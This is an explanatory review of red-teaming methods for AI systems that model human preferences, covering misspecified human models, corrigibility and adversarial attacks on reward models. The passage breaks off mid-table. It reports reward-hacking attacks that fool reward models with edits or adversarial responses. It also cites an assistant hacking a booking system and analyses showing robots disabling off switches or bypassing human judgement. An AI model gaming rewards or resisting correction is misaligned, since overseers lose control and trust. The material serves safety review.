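# Red-teaming methods for AI systems that model human preferences and behaviour

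## What these systems contain and what a review of them covers

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and deliberately search a system for failures. Developers and governments use it widely on AI systems, most often on chatbots, where testers write requests meant to draw out harmful answers. AI systems that model people need a broader search, because they choose their actions by estimating what a person wants and predicting what that person will do next. Such a system can cause harm while pursuing exactly the goal its designers gave it if one of its estimates is wrong, and testing the goal alone would miss that fault.

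### The components

For example, a robot might help an elderly woman who lives alone. At half past seven in the morning, the kitchen floor is dirty, and the robot can mop now or later.

The objective is the quantity the system is built to increase, as its designers wrote or trained it. Suppose the robot's objective is how well the resident's day goes, as she judges it. No sensor measures that, so the robot needs a preference model, which estimates what people want or would approve of. This one has learned from earlier mornings that she likes a clean kitchen and coffee at eight. Some designs instead use a goal set, the list or space of possible goals the system considers for a person, such as coffee, the radio, a walk or an hour of peace.

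The human-behaviour model predicts what people will do, including their mistakes, given their goals and situation. It predicts that the resident will come for her coffee at eight, in slippers, without looking at the floor. The world model predicts what will happen after each possible action, for instance that a mopped floor will stay wet for twenty minutes and that slippers will slide on wet tiles. The policy is the learned or computed rule the system uses to choose its actions. Here it selects mopping immediately, since the floor should be dry by ten to eight.

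On a damp day, however, the floor takes forty minutes to dry, and the resident slips. The objective was sound, and the preference model was right that she likes a clean kitchen. The fault was a misspecification in the world model, meaning a difference between a model's assumptions and the thing it models.

### Five kinds of system

Real systems rarely divide this clearly, so a reviewer first has to find out which of these parts can be tested separately.

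Chatbots usually have two explicit parts, a reward model and a policy. Developers ask people to compare answers, train the reward model (a preference model in the form of a neural network that scores outputs) on the comparisons, and then train the language model, which is the policy, to earn high scores. The score is also the training objective, so any error in the reward model is an error in the objective. Whatever the chatbot has learned about how users behave, or about the world, is spread through the language model's weights, with no separate part that a reviewer could check. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method treats the person as an outside source of feedback. Raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, and ratings of single replies give the chatbot little reason to ask what the user meant.

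Their alternative is the assistance game, an idea that goes back to work of 2014 and 2016. Two players, a person and an assistant, act in the same environment and share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ is the person's goal, which the person knows and the assistant does not. The assistant's task is to make the expected sum of these rewards over time, with later ones discounted, as large as possible. It can learn about θ only through interaction. If the resident takes out the milk, coffee becomes a likelier goal than a walk. In the simplest case this is Bayes' rule:

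P(θ | actions so far) ∝ P(θ) × π_H(first action | θ) × π_H(second action | θ) × …

The human-behaviour model, π_H, gives the probability that a person with goal θ takes a given action in the current state. The assistant relies on this model for every inference about the person's goal, so if the model is wrong, the assistant will draw wrong conclusions about what the person wants, however much behaviour it observes.

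Laidlaw and colleagues built such an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft, in a version with more than 10^400 possible goals. Its neural network has separate outputs for the person's probable goal, the person's next action, the assistant's own action and the value of the situation. The assistant uses these outputs to plan by searching over possible futures. The preference model and the human-behaviour model are both explicit, so either can be compared with real players. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models in this way, and the two that simply maximised reward predicted real players' actions poorly and finished houses faster than people did.

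Agents built to preserve human power keep more of the parts separate. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe a robot with an explicit world model, goal set, human-behaviour model and policy. The robot has no model of an individual's preferences because it never tries to infer what a particular person wants.

Recommender systems, which choose the next video or news item, typically have an explicit human-behaviour model that predicts whether a user will click, watch or share. The objective is often a weighted sum of those predictions. The behaviour model then also serves as the preference model, on the assumption that people choose what they want. These systems often lack a world model, so they may not forecast how a year of their recommendations would change the user's tastes.

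A self-driving car or delivery robot forecasts the paths of nearby pedestrians, combines the forecasts with a model of the road and of its own motion, and plans a route. The pedestrians' goals matter mainly because they help predict where people will step. In the classic design, each of these parts is a separate module. Some newer designs train a single network to go from camera image to steering, which makes the parts as hard to isolate as they are in a chatbot.

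### What red-teaming is

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency formed red teams to probe the security of classified systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* broadly, as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and together with the developers, so almost any organised test would qualify. President Biden's executive order on AI opened its definition with the same words. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes "adversarial methods" in its summary of the order's definition,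 though the order presented them only as the usual practice. Even so, taking the adversary's role is the clearest difference between red-teaming and related practices. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns regulators that a rule using the word for all AI testing would be open to almost any interpretation, and treats red-teaming as a single phase of a broader process.

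One related method is the benchmark. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes it as a standardised assessment of particular capabilities or tendencies. A benchmark for the mopping robot might replay 500 recorded mornings and count the falls, which would allow a fair comparison between two robots. A red team would look for a morning missing from the recordings, such as the damp one.

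An audit examines a system or company against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines audits of the companies that build the most capable models as rigorous third-party evaluation against relevant standards and verification of the developers' own safety and security claims. The definition includes deep access to non-public information. An audit may include red-teaming, in which testers start from a harm and look for a way to cause it, but the auditor's starting point is a standard or claim to check against the facts.

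Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. Engineers might prove that the robot never exceeds walking pace while its sensors report a person within reach. The proof covers every case in the model but no others, so the guarantee does not extend to a resident lying on the floor below the sensors' field of view. The Singapore AI Safety Institute distinguishes verification, which means checking whether the builders built the system right, from validation, which means checking whether they built the right system. Red-teaming can serve both purposes. Validation is harder for systems that model people, because their specifications contain assumptions about people.

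Most red-teaming has focused on the model. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that AI companies have narrowed it to attacks on finished models. They want reviews to start at the design stage, before anyone writes code, and to question what the designers assume about users, for example that people will not game the system or come to rely on it too much. They base their argument on the history of red-teaming and do not measure how many more faults a wider review would find. The human-power proposal gives a more precise reason for reviewing more than the model.

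### An objective derived from axioms

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, question preference models. An assistance game needs a true goal that the assistant can in principle identify, but they argue that people's goals change and cannot be identified from the available data. Their robot therefore forms no belief about anyone's actual goals and tries to keep people able to reach many possible ones. Heitzig and Potham build up the formula for this in steps and derive most of it from axioms.

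A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would count it as attained. For each goal g in the goal set, the robot computes a capability C(g), the probability that the person would reach g if she had that goal, discounted for delay. It then adds these up into the person's power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and the authors favour 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Someone who can attain each only half the time has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because the exponent gives less weight to goals attained unreliably. The axioms that force this form include the requirements that relabelling goals and adding an unreachable goal leave power unchanged. Some choices remain open, and the authors call their formula for C a pragmatic choice of the simplest workable form.

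Further steps combine the power of all the people concerned, now and later, with extra weight on those who have least. At one natural setting, no gain to someone who already has one bit of power can make up for taking another person's last bit. The policy then favours actions that lead to more long-term power, but doesn't always take the top-scoring one. One reason Heitzig and Potham give is that, because of errors in the model, some actions will only seem to empower people.

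In a small 2025 simulation, a robot shared a grid with one simulated person, who was behind a locked door. Nobody told the robot where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Because the simulation involved no real people, it could not show whether the robot's model of human behaviour was accurate.

The robot's model of the person enters the objective at the first step, because C(g) depends on what the person will do. We can use one of the paper's own results to calculate how much this matters. Suppose the robot chooses how many options to put on a menu, and a resident with a higher rationality parameter β picks the right one more reliably. The best number of options is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2 and β = 2, the best number is six. She finds the option she wants about 60% of the time and has 1.1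 bits of power. If the robot wrongly puts β at 3, it offers nineteen options and calculates that she has 2.4 bits. The same formula for power with her true β gives only 0.7 bits, less than she would have had with six options, because she finds the right one 29% of the time.

### The fault scenarios

Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers end with a call for thorough, independent red-teaming of "the whole approach", including the components that the theory takes as given. In 2025 they warned that training the world model could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so "wishful thinking", especially in four settings that describe people: how often a person acts from habit, what the habits are, how rational the person is otherwise, and what the person expects of others. The August 2026 version adds the world model's level of detail and the choice of possible goals. Neither paper defines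 "convenient", but it most naturally refers to errors that make the robot's plans look better than they are, and training may favour such errors.

In the mopping example, the world model's training was at fault if the robot had learned its drying times in dry weather. A world model can also lack detail. If it records whether a door is unlocked but not how heavy it is, it can forecast the lock correctly every time and still miss that the door is too heavy for the resident to open. Missing details also shrink the goal set, because a goal is a set of states in the world model and the robot cannot represent a goal that depends on a detail the model omits.

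Even a complete set of goals can mislead, because the formula counts all goals equally. Suppose the designers list ten kinds of tea as ten goals and going outdoors as one, all certain to be attainable. The resident then has log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. Locking the front door takes away 0.14 bits and removing all the tea takes away all 3.46, so the robot would protect her access to tea far more carefully than her freedom to leave the house. The authors hope to draw the goal set from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the robot would not need data about individuals. They expect this to reduce the risk of misjudging those individuals, but the risk would then lie in how someone divides human goals into a list. The authors also sketch a variant that needs no separately chosen goal set.

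The menu case is an example of wishful thinking about behaviour. The robot overestimates the resident's skill and counts options she cannot use. Wishful thinking can also involve other people's behaviour. For example, the robot may assume that a neighbour will always answer the door, and so report that help is at hand.

Heitzig and Potham add that a world model used for decisions will sometimes make performative predictions, which change the outcome they predict. For example, if a robot predicts that the resident will stay in bed and so leaves the curtains closed, it helps to keep her there. They also expect problems in very large settings with deciding who counts as human. A review also covers the objective itself. According to their analysis, the robot would, for most parameter values, disable a button that destroys it, because its loss would permanently disempower the people it helps.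 It might also give people false beliefs about one another where true beliefs would leave them less able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable.

The table gives one invented household fault for each component. The objective is wrong only in the first row, which is included for comparison.

| Component | What it represents | A concrete fault | The harm |
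|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The quantity the system is built to increase | It counts only the dishes the robot washes itself | The robot keeps the resident away from the sink |
| Preference model | What she wants or would approve of | It takes her politeness for approval | The robot goes on rearranging the cupboards until she cannot find her medicine |
| Goal set | The goals she might have | Going outdoors is not on the list | The robot leaves the front door locked, since by its count she loses nothing |
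| Human-behaviour model | What she will do, mistakes included | It predicts that she always checks the stove | The robot leaves a pan on the heat for her to see to, and it burns |
| World model | What happens after each action | It learned drying times in dry weather | She slips on a wet floor |
| Policy | The rule for choosing actions | It plans only ten minutes ahead | The robot mops at a quarter to eight, although its world model, run further forward, would have shown a wet floor at eight |

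## What theory shows about faults and their detection

A log of the robot's mornings would reveal some of these household faults, such as a floor that is still wet at eight. Others could stay hidden for years. For example, a robot that mistakes politeness for approval may predict everything the resident says and still be wrong about what she wants. Mathematical work on learning from behaviour explains how this can happen and helps a reviewer judge whether more data would expose a fault or only an experiment would.

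### What behaviour leaves open

A person's true preferences are identifiable if the available data could in principle single them out. Identifiability matters most in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system observes what people do and infers which rewards would explain it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts that no observer can see directly. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is a possible explanation if p, applied to R, yields exactly the behaviour observed. Suppose the resident makes coffee every morning. Two explanations fit equally well:

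- R(coffee) = 1, R(no coffee) = 0, and she takes the action with the highest reward.
- R(coffee) = −1, R(no coffee) = 0, and she takes the action with the lowest reward.

A person who makes coffee every morning may like coffee, may dislike it and always act against her own wishes, or may have no preference and make it purely from habit. All three explanations predict that she will make coffee tomorrow, so an observer cannot tell them apart by forecasting her behaviour. The same problem arises for any behaviour and any reward function, because a planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour) may produce that behaviour whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data would not help.

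The ambiguity can cause large losses. For any plan, the shortfall from the best possible score under R and the shortfall under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst possible scores under R. The plan therefore loses at least half of that gap under at least one of the two reward functions.

Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they argue that this favours the wrong ones. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. An explanation based on pure habit contains almost nothing else, so it is about as short as possible, while a realistic account that separates the resident's wishes from her lapses needs more. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a realistic account adds only a few symbols.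 This part of the argument is not a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

People nevertheless often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions about what counts as a wish or a mistake. No observation could supply these assumptions, and a robot needs some too. Asking the resident does not remove the need, because her answer is another action, and the robot must still assume something about how her answers relate to her wishes.

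Heitzig and Potham's robot avoids guessing what she wants, but to calculate her capability C(g), it must predict how she would act if she had goal g. The record contains only what she did with the goals she actually had. If she never goes outdoors, C(g) for the goal of going outdoors could be near 1 because she is able to go but doesn't care to, or near 0 because she wants to go but can't manage the steps.

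### Small errors in the human model

Designers usually assume that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. Real people are also short-sighted and forgetful, and they misjudge risks. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much such errors in the human model distort the reward a system infers. They set identifiability aside by assuming that a correct human model would lead to a single, true reward.

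Hong and colleagues first show that a robot can badly misjudge what a person wants even when its model of her behaviour is very accurate. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes her taste, with θ near 0 if she prefers low numbers and near 1 if she prefers high ones. If she picks 0.9, a robot with the standard model infers a θ close to 1. The real person behaves exactly as the model assumes, except that if her θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If that interval covers a trillionth of the range, she still picks a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes her almost perfectly. Yet her choice of 0.9 is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, the opposite of what the robot inferred. They prove that such a person exists for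 any set of observations in any problem with continuous actions. The error in the human model can be arbitrarily small while the squared error in the reward exceeds half its possible maximum.

Such a person is contrived, since she deviates at exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that exclude her, and prove this bound:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

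The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the person's own, across the situations she actually meets. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. When the condition holds, a better human model guarantees a tighter bound on the reward error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, and warn that anyone who relied on the bound there could get a very bad inference without knowing it.

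The researchers also tested how errors in the human model affect the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds and a Lunar Lander game, they simulated players who had false beliefs or were short-sighted. Errors in the inferred reward stayed small as long as the human model was nearly right. Ten people then played Lunar Lander, and many crashed early because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people and moved the assumed human model step by step from near-perfect play to the imitation. As they did so, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown number, and the human model improved along a straight path towards the correct one, which a team that did not know the correct model could not arrange.

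The guarantee is also much weaker for patient people. A discount factor γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. When the model uses γ̃ and the person's own factor is γ*, the upper bound on the divergence grows with |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)). This expression is 0.44 for factors of 0.50 and 0.59, but 90 for factors of 0.90 and 0.99, about 200 times as much for the same gap of 0.09.

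Other errors do harm only when the system uses the model in certain ways. If the resident chooses with rationality β = 2 and the robot assumes 1, it will infer rewards twice as large as they are, but in the right order, so it will still make the drink she likes best. The error matters when the robot weighs her wishes against a neighbour's, or uses β to predict how well she will choose from a long menu.

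### Options the person never had

A model of how people choose also needs a list of what they could have chosen. Choice-set misspecification is an error in that list. Suppose the resident prefers ground coffee but keeps it on a shelf she can't reach, so she drinks instant. The robot assumes she can choose either. It starts with equal odds that she prefers instant or ground, by one unit of reward in each case, and uses the noisily rational model with β = 1. Each cup of instant then multiplies the odds in favour of instant by e, about 2.7. After five cups, the robot is 99.3% sure that she prefers instant. If its list had correctly contained only instant, it would have learned nothing about her preference from those cups.

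Many designers hope to limit such damage by having the system keep a probability for every possible reward function and act cautiously while it is unsure. This approach can fail, as in the coffee example, because the robot's uncertainty disappears as the misleading evidence accumulates. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) says that keeping the uncertainty helps against accidental patterns in the data but not against systematically biased feedback. In one of her examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and approves, which teaches the assistant to do it again.

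### One wrong number in a confirmation rule

Heitzig and Potham's formula for asking before acting shows how a single error in the human-behaviour model can reach the person. In their setting, a person wants the robot to do either A or B. She gives an order, and the robot acts after she has confirmed it k − 1 times. If she fails to confirm at any point, they start again. She makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching her goal by γ. The robot picks the k that gives her the greatest capability to get what she wants:

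C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k [1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k])

The numerator is the discounted probability that she gets a whole round right, and the denominator allows for rounds she has to repeat. An order is carried out by mistake only if she errs at every step of a round, so the share of executed orders that are mistaken is ε^k / ((1 − ε)^k + ε^k).

The table shows values calculated from their formula with γ = 0.99. The person's true error rate is 10% in both rows, and the robots differ only in the error rate in their models.

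| Error rate in the robot's model | C without confirmation (k = 1) | C with one confirmation (k = 2) | The robot's choice | Executed orders that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | One confirmation | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.9796 | No confirmation | 10% |

Both robots have the same objective, so a review of the objective would pass both. The second robot would also report good results. With ζ = 2 and two possible goals, it calculates that the person has 0.94 bits of power, when she has 0.67. One confirmation would have given her 0.89 bits.

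The size of a model's error is a poor guide to the damage it does. Any estimate between about 1.1% and 13% leads to one confirmation, so a robot that put the rate at 2% would be wrong by a factor of five and still choose correctly. A much smaller error can change the decision if it crosses either threshold. A reviewer can look for such thresholds by varying the estimate and watching the choice, then check whether data on real users put the rate safely on one side.

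The formula also assumes that a mistaken order does not make a mistaken confirmation more likely. But someone who has confused A with B will probably confirm the wrong one too. If she confirmed half her mistaken orders and still confirmed 90% of the correct ones, about 6% of executed orders would be mistaken, five times the figure in the table. A reviewer who checked only the error rate would miss this.

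### The off switch

Overestimating human error causes a different problem. Robots in assistance games appeared to be provably corrigible, meaning that they would let people correct them or turn them off. In the off-switch game, the robot can act at once, shut itself down, or propose an action and let the person decide. If the robot is unsure whether its action is good and the person always decides correctly, the robot does best by proposing the action, because the person will stop it only when stopping is better.

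Suppose a robot can act at once or defer to a person, who decides whether it acts or shuts down. The action is worth +4 or −2 with equal probability, and shutting down is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 1, and deferring to a person who never errs has an expected value of 2. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth 2 − 3ε, so the robot does better alone once ε exceeds a third. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. At 95% confidence, acting alone is worth 3.7 and deferring is worth 3.8 − 3.9ε, so the robot stops deferring when it estimates her error rate to be above 2.6%. A robot that overestimates her error rate may therefore bypass a person whose judgement is sound.

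*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists further changes that break the proof. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) If the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot told to shut down may infer only that its first proposal was bad, wait a round and propose something else. Adding "wait" as a third answer fixes this, because a person who wants a different action can then reject the proposal without using the off switch. If questions take up the person's time, the robot will act without asking when it is fairly sure. The essay describes its robots' failures as somewhat reassuring, since they mostly pause or look for more information and seldom do what the person has just rejected.

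A commenter on the essay objected to its emphasis on irrational people. The commenter argued that if the robot knows exactly how a person errs, it can correct for that and most of the argument still holds, so the serious danger is a wrong model of the errors. The author agreed that this is a severe problem and favoured methods that stay reliable when the human model is wrong, since no model of people will ever be exact. The commenter also doubted the essay's suggestion that people be asked to approve only small, simple actions. Someone asked to approve single bits sent over an internet connection could read each one without knowing what they do together.

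### How planning selects errors

Low average error on test data doesn't rule out a serious fault, because a planning system chooses the plan its model scores highest. Suppose true scores run from 0 to 1 and the best plan is worth 0.9. A reward model scores every plan correctly except one, which is worthless but gets a score of 1. If that plan makes up one in 10,000 cases in the data, the average error is only 0.0001, but the system will choose it every time and get 0 instead of 0.9. A test set of 10,000 random cases has a 37% chance of not containing the plan.

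Keeping the robot's policy close to the data limits the loss. If the robot may choose each plan at most ten times as often as it appears in the data, the average error on its choices is at most ten times the test error, or 0.001. But this limit also prevents the robot from often choosing good plans that are rare in the data.

Dragan describes two ways such blind spots arise. A harmful feature may never occur in training, so the reward model never learns to penalise it. Or a feature may be good in small amounts but bad in large ones. For example, a little persuasion can help a student learn, but a reward model trained only on mild persuasion may score heavy persuasion even higher. Experimenters have measured the resulting over-optimisation in trained reward models.

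A robot also tends to choose a plan it overrates when no single plan is badly misjudged. Suppose it compares N equally good plans, and its forecast of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. If it chooses the plan with the highest forecast, it chooses the one with the largest error in its favour. The probability that all N errors are smaller than x standard deviations is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single error. Setting this to one half and solving for x gives the median of the largest error, which is close to the mean. The chosen plan is typically overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000.

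Each forecast was unbiased, and a test on randomly picked plans would find an average error of zero. The bias comes entirely from choosing the plan with the best forecast, and it grows as the robot considers more plans. This is one way Heitzig and Potham's "wishful thinking" can arise without any fault in training. If one plan relies on the resident noticing a wet floor and another on her neighbour answering the door, the robot will tend to pick the plan that relies on the person it has overrated most.

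Real plans differ in quality, which weakens the effect. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, the highest-rated of 100 plans is overrated by about 1.8 standard deviations of the error, and half of its apparent advantage over an average plan is error. Errors that all plans share do not affect which plan is chosen. Errors with occasional extreme values make the selection worse.

Heitzig and Potham's robot is partly protected against such errors because it doesn't always choose the top-scoring plan. If all the plans are equally good and each additional standard deviation in the forecast multiplies a plan's chance of selection by e, the chosen plan is overrated by about one standard deviation on average, even when there are 1,000 plans. This way of choosing doesn't protect against an error that all the plans share, such as an inflated estimate of the resident's eyesight, and it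 sometimes makes the robot pass over plans that really are better.

### Predictions that change the outcome

So far the person's behaviour has not depended on the robot's predictions. Performative predictions change the behaviour they predict. Suppose that before the robot arrived, the resident got up by eight on 90% of mornings. The robot now forecasts the probability f that she will do so and prepares the kitchen accordingly. The more it prepares, the more likely she is to get up. Let the true probability be 0.3 + 0.6f. A forecast of 0.90 matches the old data perfectly, but once the robot acts on it, she gets up by eight on 84% of mornings. Retrained on the new data, the robot forecasts 0.84 and prepares a little less, and the figure drops to 80%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the figure both settle at 75%. The robot is then perfectly calibrated, but she gets up by eight less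 often than before it arrived.

A reviewer can't detect this from past data. Records from before the robot arrived contain no reactions to its forecasts. Records made afterwards under one steady forecast would look the same as those of someone who gets up on 75% of mornings whatever the robot does. To tell the two people apart, a reviewer has to vary what the robot does. If it prepares as if its forecast were 0.5 on some randomly chosen mornings and 0.9 on others, the person who reacts to it will get up on 60% and 84% of them respectively, and the difference shows the effect of the robot's preparations. Heitzig and Potham suggest asking a predictor counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody acted on its forecast. A reviewer would still need to check the answers against mornings on which nobody did.

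The same process can change what people want. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, an essay by Armstrong, imagines a robot that can begin by manipulating a person, for instance with propaganda or drugs. She will then act on one set of preferences if it manipulates her and another if it doesn't. If the robot treats her later behaviour as evidence of what she wanted all along, it can choose its own objective while calculating that it has only learned about her, and it has reason to prefer whichever set is easier to satisfy. Armstrong considers rescaling the two sets so that the robot has no reason to favour either, but the robot would first have to recognise that there are two. A reader pointed out that the standard assistance game can't represent the manipulation, because it treats the person's goal as something no action can change. More fundamentally, Armstrong argues that a robot able to classify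 all its manipulative actions would already have the knowledge that behaviour fails to provide.

### What a reviewer can test

Each of these mechanisms suggests a test, and most of the tests require more than a record of past behaviour.

| Possible fault | Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour fits several sets of preferences | Replace the assumption that links behaviour to wishes with another that predicts the same behaviour | The robot's plans change although its forecasts do not |
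| Wrong human-behaviour model | Vary error rates, short-sightedness and rationality over plausible ranges | A decision flips within the range that user data allow |
| Wrong list of options | Ask people which options they knew about and could use | The robot has learned from choices they never had |
| Resistance to correction | Raise the assumed human error rate and the robot's confidence, then order it to stop | It carries on |
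| Selected errors | Compare forecasts with outcomes for the plans the robot picks and for random plans | Only the chosen plans fall short |
| Performative predictions | Randomise the actions that follow from a forecast | The outcome changes with the action |

Some of these tests need few observations. A reviewer could catch the robot that assumed a 1% error rate by watching 50 orders. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be only 0.5%, and seeing five would be very unlikely if the rate were 1%. If the true rate were close to 1.1%, the reviewer would need far more observations to tell which side of the threshold it was on.

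Even the simple version depends on knowing which orders were mistakes. The reviewer could ask the person afterwards, but this assumes that her later answer is a better guide to her wishes than the order was. That is usually reasonable, but less so if the robot has spent the intervening hour persuading her that she wanted B. No behavioural test can settle whether the order or the later answer expresses what she wants, because any further answer or action would need the same kind of interpretation. The designers can state the assumption they rely on, and reviewers can check whether the system follows it and how much depends on it, but the people it concerns should judge whether it is acceptable.

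## Experiments that attack preference models

A reward model is the easiest kind of preference model to attack because it assigns a score to any text. A reviewer can use it to score thousands of texts quickly and look for errors before any policy has learned to exploit them.

### How comparisons become scores

To build a reward model, developers replace the last layer of a language model so that it outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses to score the one people preferred higher. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparisons, links scores to choices. For a prompt x, responses A and B, and a score R:

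P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of 2 points means that the model expects people to prefer A 88% of the time. Training minimises the average, over all recorded pairs, of

−log σ(R(x, preferred response) − R(x, rejected response))

A pair adds 0.13 to this sum if the preferred response leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points.

Only the differences between a preference model's scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training also does little to constrain the scores of unfamiliar texts, such as responses without punctuation.

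Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise the average of

R(x, y) − β × KL

where y is the policy's response and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the language model it started as. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Because optimisation selects errors in the policy's favour, a low price invites over-optimisation.

A reward model fails when it gives a high score to a response people would reject, or when an irrelevant change reverses its ranking of two responses. To detect either failure, researchers need a separate measure of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used another reward model, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. They trained a proxy reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then tracked the gold score as they optimised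 a policy against the proxy. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) summarise the result by saying that the true reward falls predictably as the policy moves away from its starting point. Later experiments search for failures directly instead of waiting for a policy to find them during training.

### Controlled edits

The simplest attack changes only one feature of a response. Suppose a user asks when the pharmacy closes, and a reviewer has the reward model score two answers, "At six" and "What a thoughtful question! At six." If the second scores 0.7 points higher, the model predicts that 67% of people would prefer it because of the flattery. The reviewer can test this prediction by asking people which answer they prefer. The same method can test length, by adding only repetition, and format, by turning a paragraph into a list without changing the words.

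*reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 transformations to the examples in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Some use a language model to paraphrase the text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes others that convert the text to speech and back, or target code, mathematics or safety prompts. Some of the noisier transformations may alter the meaning, which could make a changed score correct, so someone also has to check the edited texts.

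A reviewer must first guess which features of a response to edit. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates this step by generating possible explanations for a reward model's scores and testing them on counterfactual versions of the responses. It identified six potential mechanisms of reward hacking in one model from 50 response pairs. GPT-4o then creates training data for repairing the model by rewriting the rejected response in a pair, adding the suspected cue without improving the substance.

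Testing single edits can understate the danger, because small changes add up. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, took 100 prompts, each with one good response and three rejected ones, and kept only prompts that every model under test initially ranked correctly. A program made small edits to a rejected response, kept the 16 highest-scoring versions and repeated this for up to 512 steps. Misspellings and deleted, doubled or swapped words lifted 93% of the rejected responses above the good one. Replacing words with others that fit the context worked for 99%, after 49 steps on average. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raised its score in only 2.3% of cases.

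In these tests, Tamber and colleagues did not relabel the responses after editing them, but relied on the benchmark's original label of each as the worse response. That is safe for misspellings, but dozens of well-chosen replacement words could correct whatever had made a response bad.

### Training a policy to find failures

Edits stay close to an existing response. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write new responses that expose the target's errors. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a second reward model as a cheap substitute for a human judge. The attacking model receives a prompt, writes a response and earns

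R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score and λ is around 10. It earns this only if R₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt. Otherwise it gets a large penalty. The best strategy is therefore to write something that the target rates above average and the second model rates as terrible. A final filter keeps only responses on which the two models disagree far more than usual.

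Disagreement between the reward models was a good sign of poor quality only when it was large. In a test with a gold model, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacking model's responses. The attack succeeded 93% of the time in this setting, but 16% of the time when both reward models had equal weight, and never when responses were not required to score above average.

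Bukharin and colleagues then used a model with 8 billion parameters to attack three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion. Four people compared attack responses with ordinary ones, 50 for each method, without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models also judged the results. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attack response and the judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded according to each judge.

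| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | A text that scored high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | The prompt, repeated |
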